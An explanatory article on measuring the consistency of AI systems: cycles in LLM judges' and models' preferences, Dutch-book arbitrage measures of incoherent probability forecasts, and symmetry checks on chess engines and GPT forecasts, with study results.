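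The money pump only works on someone whose preferences stay fixed and who considers each trade separately. Someone who anticipated the third trade could refuse the first.

### Telling a cycle from noise

A chooser with a perfectly good ranking can still produce a cycle by mistake. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the lower option 30% of the time in every pair. One round of three questions then produces a cycle 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7). Researchers therefore repeat the questions, or read the model's probabilities directly, and test those probabilities against one of two rules:

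- **Weak stochastic transitivity.** If the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity.** Under the same conditions, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of the other two choices.

For example, suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time:

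| A chosen over C | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 60% | Satisfied | Violated |
| 40% | Violated | Violated |

The strong rule follows from a simple random utility model. Each option has a fixed score θ, a random error changes the score at every comparison, and the chooser picks the option with the higher total. In a common version, called the Bradley–Terry model,

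P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, the probability of choosing the leader is 73% in each of those pairs and 88% for A over C. A's lead over C is the sum of the other two leads, so that choice must be at least as reliable as either of the others. Choices that violate the strong rule therefore can't come from a single ranking with this kind of noise, even if the majority choices contain no cycle.

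However, the argument assumes that the errors are independent and equally large for every option. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. The model then chooses A over B 63% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 75% of the time. These choices break the strong rule even though the average scores clearly rank A above B and B above C.

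### Cycles in models used as judges

Developers often have a language model compare two answers and pick the better one, because human judges are slow and expensive. If the model's choices are circular, the ranking of the systems that wrote the answers can depend on which systems the model compared.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three models as judges of answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. They asked about each pair of answers three times at temperature zero and took the majority verdict. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They treated a triple of answers as untestable if one answer had won both of the first two comparisons, because the third could not then create a cycle. Excluding such triples raises the rates. Although GPT-4o had far fewer cycles than Gemini-2.5, it agreed with human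 preferences only slightly more often (69.4% compared with 68.3%).

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found lower averages, but the cycles were unevenly distributed. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples per document. The table shows their results for coherence.

| Judge | Average cycle rate | Documents with at least one cycle | Rate on the worst document |
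|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

The share of documents with at least one cycle reached 66.7% for one judge on fluency, though a single cycle among a document's 56 triples is enough to count. Llama's worst document had only two cycles, while Mistral's worst had 17, more than coin flips would produce on average. Mistral's verdicts on that document are therefore close to worthless, which is not apparent from the 4.1% average. Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by overriding as few verdicts as possible, but this did not consistently bring them closer to human rankings.

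Cycles are more common when the options are close in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from sets of three models. It produced cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the models clearly differed in ability and 8.5% when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21–23% of instructions however similar the models were, which is not much better than random choice.

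### How order effects and forced choices create cycles

Order effects can create a cycle or hide a lack of preference. Suppose a judge always picks the answer shown first. If the pairs are (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. If the last pair is shown as (A, C) instead, its choices fit the ranking A, B, C, even though it never compared the answers.

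The order of the options can have a very large effect on a model's choices. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between pairs of texts in both orders, and in one set of comparisons the order alone decided about 42% of the choices. Across 27 runs, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. A simple test for such effects is to offer the same option under two labels, which should receive the same probability, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains.

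The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, so that a judge that always picks the first answer produces a tie. Xu and colleagues found that this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17–44% compared with choosing the order at random. But some cycles remained even where the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are close in quality, the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, which can create a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

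Forced choices make the problem worse, because a model with no preference still has to pick something. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and different amounts of money. It always took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, but when the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option had that label. They conclude that models have learned to express indifference by answering "always A" or "always B", and they found that a single scale fit the choices much better after averaging over both orders. An ordinary position bias that decides the outcome whenever a preference is weak should also produce that result.

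Many models decline to choose when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, asked to state their preferences, answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48.2% and 100% of the time. But allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles in tests by Xu and colleagues. One possible reason is that consistency also requires ties to be transitive. A judge that sees no difference between A and B and none between B and C should not prefer A to C, but it may do so because small differences can add up to a noticeable one.

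### The claim that models have a single scale of values

Mazeika and colleagues studied what models prefer when given no criterion for choosing. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times with the two outcomes in each order. They concentrated on the pairs that would reveal most about the ranking rather than comparing every pair.

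They then fitted a random utility model that gives each outcome its own average score μ and its own amount of variation σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a standardised lead into a probability. Larger models' choices fitted this model better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

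Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to some of the choices made by seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. These rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, and the models also passed the transitivity checks. However, the study reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour.

A low cycle rate is easier to achieve with such varied outcomes, because almost any chooser would prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, and random errors rarely reverse strong preferences. The fitted scale can also suggest preferences that a model would not otherwise express. For example, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that the forced choices did not allow the model to value those lives equally,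 and reports that adding a neutral option can produce very different results.

### Evidence against one ranking with simple noise

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the choices of seven open models. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings, presented the items in both orders, and labelled them with random letters.

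They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For comparison, they simulated a chooser with a single ranking, which picked one item over another with a probability that depended only on how far apart the two were. The models' shortfall was larger than the simulated chooser's in nearly every combination of model and task. It was larger in every combination when they fixed the wording and the order, so variation in wording or order doesn't explain the result. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

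The size of the effect varied widely. With wording and order fixed, the typical excess shortfall was 9 percentage points per triple for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

Chawla and colleagues present their result as evidence against the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, but it does not rule that model out. Their test assumes that errors are equally large for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the variation differ between outcomes. The example with scores of 2, 1 and 0 shows that such differences can break the strong rule without changing the ranking.

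Their explanation is that a model switches between several rankings, each free of cycles. Suppose it follows the orders ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Condorcet described the same paradox for majority voting in the 18th century. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking, especially for half-lives and the car dilemmas. But in eight of the 28 combinations, the mixture reduced to a single ranking, yet the choices still violated the strong rule, so those violations must have another cause.

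The city comparisons show that inconsistency is sometimes plain error. One of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the model's main ranking put it 41st. Both are wrong, since Denver is the 19th largest US city.

### A test on moral values

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested five models with their reasoning switched off. The models read pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the morally worse one. Each description violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. The seven principles form 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two presentation orders, each model produced 12 sets of choices, for a total of 60. The researchers took the probability of each choice from the model's first token, so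 sampling noise did not affect the results.

| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches every pair at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking matches every pair at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings could produce all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

A model's choices can pass the 50% test for a single ranking even when no mixture of rankings could produce them. For example, a model might always choose A over B and B over C, but choose A over C only half the time. Its majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. But to produce the first two results, every ranking in a mixture would need to have A above B and B above C. Every ranking would then also have A above C, so no mixture could produce the 50% rate.

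Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable, but 36 of 60 sets is far more than chance would produce. If a coin flip decided each of the 21 pairs, only about one set in 400 would yield a complete ranking (7!/2²¹), since a single cycle among the 35 triples is enough to fail. GPT-5.2 did best: 10 of its 12 sets passed the 50% test and six passed the 90% test.

The order effects are more damaging. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, it moved violations of physical care from the worst of the seven to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

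Averaging each model's 12 sets concealed this. In Wasson and colleagues' averaged results, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual ones. The two earlier studies also combined results across prompts. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the effect of order but may produce a more consistent ranking than a user would meet in any one conversation. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to choices pooled across wordings and orders, so some of the rankings they found may reflect the prompts.

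### Must preferences be transitive?

One argument against the requirement is that different considerations can matter in different pairs. Suppose a doctor has one free bed. Ann should get it before Ben because she is sicker, and Ben should get it before Carl because Ben has waited longer. But the doctor has promised Carl that he will go before Ann. The promise matters only when choosing between Carl and Ann, so each judgement seems reasonable even though together they form a cycle.

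A common reply is that the options have been described too briefly. "Ann gets the bed" is a different outcome if it breaks a promise, and once the description includes the promise, the doctor is no longer comparing the same three options. This saves transitivity, but if any difference between situations can count as part of the outcome, every cycle can be explained away and the test can no longer detect anything. For the test to work, someone has to decide which differences may count.

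Another reply is that the doctor must eventually choose among all three patients. The pairwise judgements don't determine this choice, so the doctor has to weigh illness, waiting time and the promise together. But that doesn't show that any of the pairwise judgements was mistaken. The money pump doesn't show this either, because the doctor could keep all three judgements and still refuse a series of trades that leads back to the start.

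The objection has little force where the task calls for a ranking. Only population matters when comparing the sizes of cities, and a judge that ranks systems needs a standard that applies to all of them. The objection also does not excuse a model that changes its verdict when two descriptions swap places, since their order is not a moral consideration. The objection is strongest for cycles that persist in both orders, such as those Xu and colleagues found among answers of similar quality. A researcher could investigate these cycles by offering all three options at once and asking the model to explain its choice in each pair.

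## Probabilities that do not add up

Circular preferences are sometimes defensible, but it is a mistake to give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain, because exactly one of the two will happen. As with the money pump, a trader can profit from the mistake. Suppose a model treats each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The trader sells the model both tickets for a total of $1.10 and later pays out exactly $1, gaining 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever stated the probabilities is called a Dutch book.

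### De Finetti's theorem

Probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that they are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

One half of the theorem is that no Dutch book exists if the prices come from a single distribution. Every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, but bets that together made money in every possible outcome would have an average profit above zero. The other half is that a Dutch book exists whenever the probabilities are incoherent.

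*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that a search for Dutch books tests every rule of probability at once, while a negation check tests only one and can miss violations of the others. If the search finds no Dutch book, no other test of the same answers can show that they conflict.

A Dutch book is evidence that someone's probabilities are inconsistent, but it doesn't predict that they will lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that they can refuse to bet, or may happen to win. Requiring probabilities to avoid Dutch books can also be too strict. Someone who gives a provable mathematical statement a 50% chance is open to a Dutch book, but 50% may be sensible if they have not seen the proof. This problem matters less when the logic is simple, as with the probabilities of rain and no rain.

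### Guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee for each unit staked. They call it the arbitrage profit:

profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses the stakes that maximise profit in the worst outcome. Total stakes are limited because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

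In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations:

| Event | Stated probability | Trader's bet | Nearest coherent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy ⅓ | 0.4111 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy ⅓ | 0.3944 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell ⅓ | 0.8056 |

The first two probabilities should sum to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. The trader pays 0.2611 for the first two bets, receives 0.2722 for the third, and keeps the 0.0111 difference wherever the return lands. If it lands between −1 and 1, the trader collects ⅓ on one of the first two bets and pays out ⅓ on the third. If it lands elsewhere, no bet pays out.

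The last column shows that this profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Making the three probabilities fit means closing a gap of 0.0334, so at least one of them must move by at least a third of that, or 0.0111. The same holds for any set of events. No set of bets guarantees a profit at coherent prices. If each stated price is within d of a coherent one, a trader with one unit to stake can gain at most d from the difference. The guaranteed profit therefore can't exceed the distance to the nearest coherent prices, and the minimax theorem shows that the best bets reach it.

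Philosophers and computer scientists had already developed this measure. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) divided the sure loss by the size of the bets in several ways. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) proved that the sure loss equals the largest single change needed to restore coherence if the total stake is capped, and the sum of the changes if each bet is capped separately.

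Paleka and colleagues objected to measuring how far two probabilities are from summing to 1, and their objection also applies to arbitrage profit. Their two examples, 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.89 with 0.01, both give an arbitrage profit of 0.05, whereas their own metric penalises the second pair more.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025. Each prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. The four ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users.

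They studied GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, in most detail. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models gave their answers to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

None of the other 14 models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a lower average. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. On a typical stock-day, at least one of that model's probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The researchers had chosen GPT-OSS-120B partly because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials. They ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the order might change under other conditions.

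Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. One range is hundredfold and the other 10% partly because the scales differ. Next-day returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster would probably score close to 0.2. The Brier score also squares errors, so missing the best possible probability by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the expected score. It is fairer to compare how many pairs of models differed reliably on each measure. Of the 105 pairs, 101 did in arbitrage profit and 32 in Brier score. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which could affect their accuracy.

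A forecaster can be incoherent and still be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A weather app always gives rain a probability of 0% or 100% and is always right, but it gives "no rain" 50% every day. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, because half of the days with a 50% forecast of no rain are dry. But the two probabilities for each day sum to 50% or 150%. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, uses a case like this to show that counting coherence violations does not measure miscalibration. The distinction matters for products such as Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its documentation describes it as calibrated, but an audit that Kato cites found that the sum of its probabilities for a question and its negation differed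 from 1 by an average of 0.064.

### What changes a model's coherence

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, still asking about the same 14 events:

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Ask all 14 questions in one prompt | Fell almost to zero |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Fell |
| Add the past frequency of each range | Fell |
| Ask about two events that are not complements | Rose |
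| Name the company | Rose somewhat |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rose a lot |
| Tell the model to count past returns in each range, then apply judgement | Rose a lot |
| Add an irrelevant remark from the user | Rose for at least six of seven remarks |

The irrelevant remarks raised incoherence up to tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a measurable effect. The largest increases came from a remark that the user felt optimistic and another that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%".

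But the gut feeling is a flawed test. The same remark appeared with every question, so the user thought an event had a 70% chance in one session and thought the same about its complement in another. A model that gave the user's opinion some weight would have different evidence in the two sessions, so its answers would not need to sum to 1. The remarks about coffee and a phone battery at 70% avoid this problem because neither is evidence about the stock.

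Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only a little. The model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions, so there was little random variation to remove.

Incoherence also rose when questions linked two stocks or several days. For example, the probability that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that it falls sharply while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. Adding the 16 joint questions about two stocks raised the average profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can never reduce the profit, because they give the trader more bets to choose from, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions. In one version, the joint events completed a sum like the one above, while in the other they were spread out so that they did not. The sets that completed a sum had a higher profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.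 Since both versions had the same number of questions, the difference must come from the logical links.

The method also works on events whose outcomes no one will know for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

### Errors that resemble people's

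People's probability judgements are incoherent in a systematic way, and earlier language models showed the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama-2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics and society. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

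P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

This sum has two positive terms and one negative term. In people and all four models, such sums tended to come out above zero. Sums with two extra positive terms were even further from zero, while sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms were close to zero.

A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster's underlying probabilities are coherent, but each answer is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. If the underlying values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two answers now add up to 0.60, which is 0.1 more than the third, because the added 0.1 is counted twice in the sum and only once in the third answer. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation of this kind, in which the forecaster combines limited evidence with a prior expectation centred on 50%. They acknowledge that random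 noise in the forecaster's evidence could also explain the results. Larger models had smaller errors but were not fully coherent.

If this explanation were complete, a single correction would recover a coherent forecast from the distorted answers. It doesn't seem to work for current models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, which requires a direct answer to match one built up from separate cases. In one example, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be either careful or careless. The chance that the plant will close should be

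P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each probability in a separate session and repeated some questions in three wordings, to distinguish lasting inconsistency from sensitivity to phrasing. In the models with the clearest lasting inconsistency, the size and direction of the errors varied mostly from problem to problem. The average error was also in opposite directions for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No fixed correction would repair these errors, and a tendency in all models to answer too close to 50% would not explain them. In the stock example, the two parts summed to less than the whole, which does not fit the human pattern either.

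### Does the model have one underlying distribution?

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it received all 14 questions at once. The probabilities of the four ranges determine the other ten answers, so a model can be coherent by choosing four numbers that sum to 1 and adding them as needed, without an existing forecast for the stock. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has a single underlying distribution that it reports badly when the questions come one at a time. Andrews and Sarkar conclude only that models may be capable of more coherent forecasts when prompted to reason across events. They also caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs.

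Some of the incoherence in the example may come from miscounting. The probabilities 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 match 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 past returns. The model probably counted the returns in each range and made a mistake, since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. This would explain why its answers hardly varied between runs and why supplying the frequencies made it more coherent. If so, its separate answers are consistent to the extent that it applies the same counting method to the same data in the prompt. The model could then be coherent across sessions without storing any distribution, just as it can pass a reversal check with two separate entries that happen to match.

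Questions about world events are a harder test because the prompt contains no data to count. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen 2.5-32B on 30 sets of such questions, ten for each of three rules. Gemini broke all three in separate chats:

| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent descriptions must have equal probabilities | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | A death toll in four figures from the same conflict: 10% |
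| An event cannot be more likely than one it implies | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 in 2026: 80% | It closes below $140: 90% |
| An event and its complement must sum to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |

In separate chats, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in one chat, with the earlier answers visible, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma broke a rule in one of the 30 sets. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent common representation across conversations.

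The rates in separate chats probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted any difference as a violation, however small, and sampled answers with some randomness. Each test of nested events used six thresholds, which gave 15 chances to fail. Some pairs were invalid. One treated "Elon Musk is removed as chief executive of Tesla" and "Musk is still chief executive" as complements, but Musk could resign. Another overlooked that a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Still, none of this makes 35% and 88% an acceptable pair of forecasts for Taiwan. The good results within one chat are also weak evidence that the model has a single probability distribution, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100%.

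The newest models can be much more coherent across sessions, at least when the prompt supplies the evidence. In Potash's tests, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their case-by-case calculations by less than two percentage points on average. On the simpler problems that stated every number, all seven models were nearly exact. The gaps were largest when the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts. On these problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was equivalent to the difference between 50% and 69%. Coherence across sessions seems to depend heavily on how tightly the prompt determines the answer.

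A more direct test would put all 14 stock questions to a model in several sessions, changing only an irrelevant detail such as the remark about coffee. If each set of answers were coherent but the sets disagreed, the model would be constructing a new distribution each time. If the sets agreed and the answers to single questions scattered around them, it would be more plausible that the model has one distribution and reports it with errors. The same test on the chance of a blockade of Taiwan would be more informative, because the model could not make its answers agree by using a table of past returns. The role in the prompt should stay the same throughout because, as Andrews notes, it is not clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles.

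## Checking a chess engine, a forecaster and bail decisions without an answer key

We will eventually be able to check a forecast about Taiwan against what happens, but we have no such check for most moves by a chess engine that plays better than any human. Observers can see that the engine wins, but nobody plays well enough to say which of its individual judgements were mistaken. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues published the first worked proposal for evaluating such systems and tried it on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

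They argue that a broken rule proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't identify which one. The size of the violation also sets a minimum size for the error. For example, if two probabilities should be equal but differ by 70 percentage points, at least one must be off by 35 points or more. Proving that a system never breaks a rule is infeasible for most rules, because the proof would have to cover every possible input.

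### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It evaluates a position on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. It also estimates the probability of a draw. If q is the evaluation and d the probability of a draw, the chance of winning is

(q + 1 − d) / 2.

An evaluation of 0.2 with a 40% chance of a draw therefore means a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing.

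Fluri and colleagues tested four rules that any amateur player can verify:

- **Mirrored positions.** If White and Black exchange set-ups and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move faces the same situation as before.
- **Rotations and reflections.** Turning the board usually changes the game, because pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started. Without pawns or castling, the orientation of the board makes no difference.
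- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning.
- **Recommended moves.** If the engine plays the move it considers best, its estimate of the outcome should stay roughly the same.

For three of the rules, the researchers used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The rotation and reflection checks needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random. They compared each of these with seven transformed versions and recorded the largest difference, which gave this check more chances to find an inconsistency. Leela searched 400 positions, or nodes, for each evaluation.

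| Check | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 19.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| Recommended moves | 19.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Forced moves | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. Rotating one board changed Leela's estimate of White's chance of winning from 1% to 71%. In a position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. The second failure is more worrying, since Leela would have played the losing move.

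Leela was more consistent when it searched more nodes. When it searched 1,600 nodes instead of 400, the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 10.5%, and the share above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.06%.

The researchers also tested two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by experts. They set each to play about as well as Leela. On rotated and reflected positions, the neural-network version's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of cases and the rule-based version's in 0.4%. But the rule-based version had searched far more nodes, and when the researchers limited it to the same number as the other, its failure rate rose to 6.9%. Engines of similar playing strength can therefore differ a lot in consistency, and the amount of search seems to matter more than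 the quality of the evaluation function.

### Are these errors or unfinished searches?

In the online discussion of the paper, a chess player doubted that Leela was superhuman with so little search. One of the researchers cited estimated ratings of about 3,000 at 100 nodes and 3,300 at 1,000 nodes. No human has ever been rated as high as 2,900, and the player largely withdrew the objection.

The player's better point was that Leela, on their own computer, found the winning move in both versions of one mirrored position after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The researcher replied that individual failures may not carry over to other versions of Leela, but that early trials had suggested the overall results would be similar.

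Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, investigated the same problem in Stockfish. An earlier study had found many violations when Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player). Martin and colleagues reproduced them, but found far fewer when they used positions from real games and had Stockfish look 20 half-moves ahead. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the violations always disappeared once Stockfish looked far enough ahead.

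They traced many of the violations to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. To save time, Stockfish skips lines that cannot beat one it has already found, so the order affects which lines it examines. Transforming the board changes that order. When the researchers forced Stockfish to use matching orders, 95% of the differences between mirrored random positions disappeared at ten half-moves, as did 64% of those between positions from real games. At 20 half-moves, the same change completely removed at most 10% of the differences, though it made about half of them negligible. Martin and colleagues consider the behaviour a feature, not a bug, because removing it would slow the engine without improving its play.

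This explains the errors but doesn't make the evaluations correct. If an engine gives very different evaluations to equivalent positions, at least one is badly wrong, even if the cause is a sensible shortcut. The defence is more convincing for small differences. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw, so an evaluation of 0.3 can only be a rough estimate, and a difference of 0.05 between two such estimates is hardly a fault.

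### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Fluri and colleagues then tested early-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about the future. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers asked each question three times at temperature zero and took the median. Every violation metric ran from 0 to 1, and a violation counted as strong if it exceeded 0.2. For negation, a violation was strong if the probabilities of an event happening and not happening added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

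| Check | Test | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 questions and their opposites | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 questions, each in four wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 quantities, each forecast for five years between 2025 and 2040 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 pairs of related events | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity check used quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest or the men's 100-metre record. Its metric compares only the order of the forecasts, so a predicted record that gets worse by a hundredth of a second counts as much as one that gets worse by a whole second.

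Bayes' rule requires that

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. In one test, A was a Republican victory in the 2024 US presidential election and B was a Republican victory in the popular vote. GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3.5 on this check, which the researchers took as a sign that complicated checks might keep exposing errors as models improve.

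The failure rate is high partly because the metric takes the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold for a strong violation. If one side is 0.45 and the other 0.40, the violation is 0.22 and counts as strong, although the same gap on the negation check would not. Comparing the two models is fairer because both were scored with the same metric, and GPT-4's average violation was only slightly smaller (0.25 compared with 0.28).

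Random variation explains few of the paraphrase failures. When the researchers repeated one wording four times instead of using four different ones, GPT-3.5's rate of strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%. Some of its worst negation failures came from misreading the question, or from reasoning correctly and then giving the probability of the opposite event.

The researchers checked the paraphrases by hand but conceded they might have missed some bad ones, so a few tests may have been invalid. One of their published examples treats "at least 100 deaths" and "no less than 100 casualties" as equivalent. Casualties can include the wounded, so a model would be right to give the second event a higher probability.

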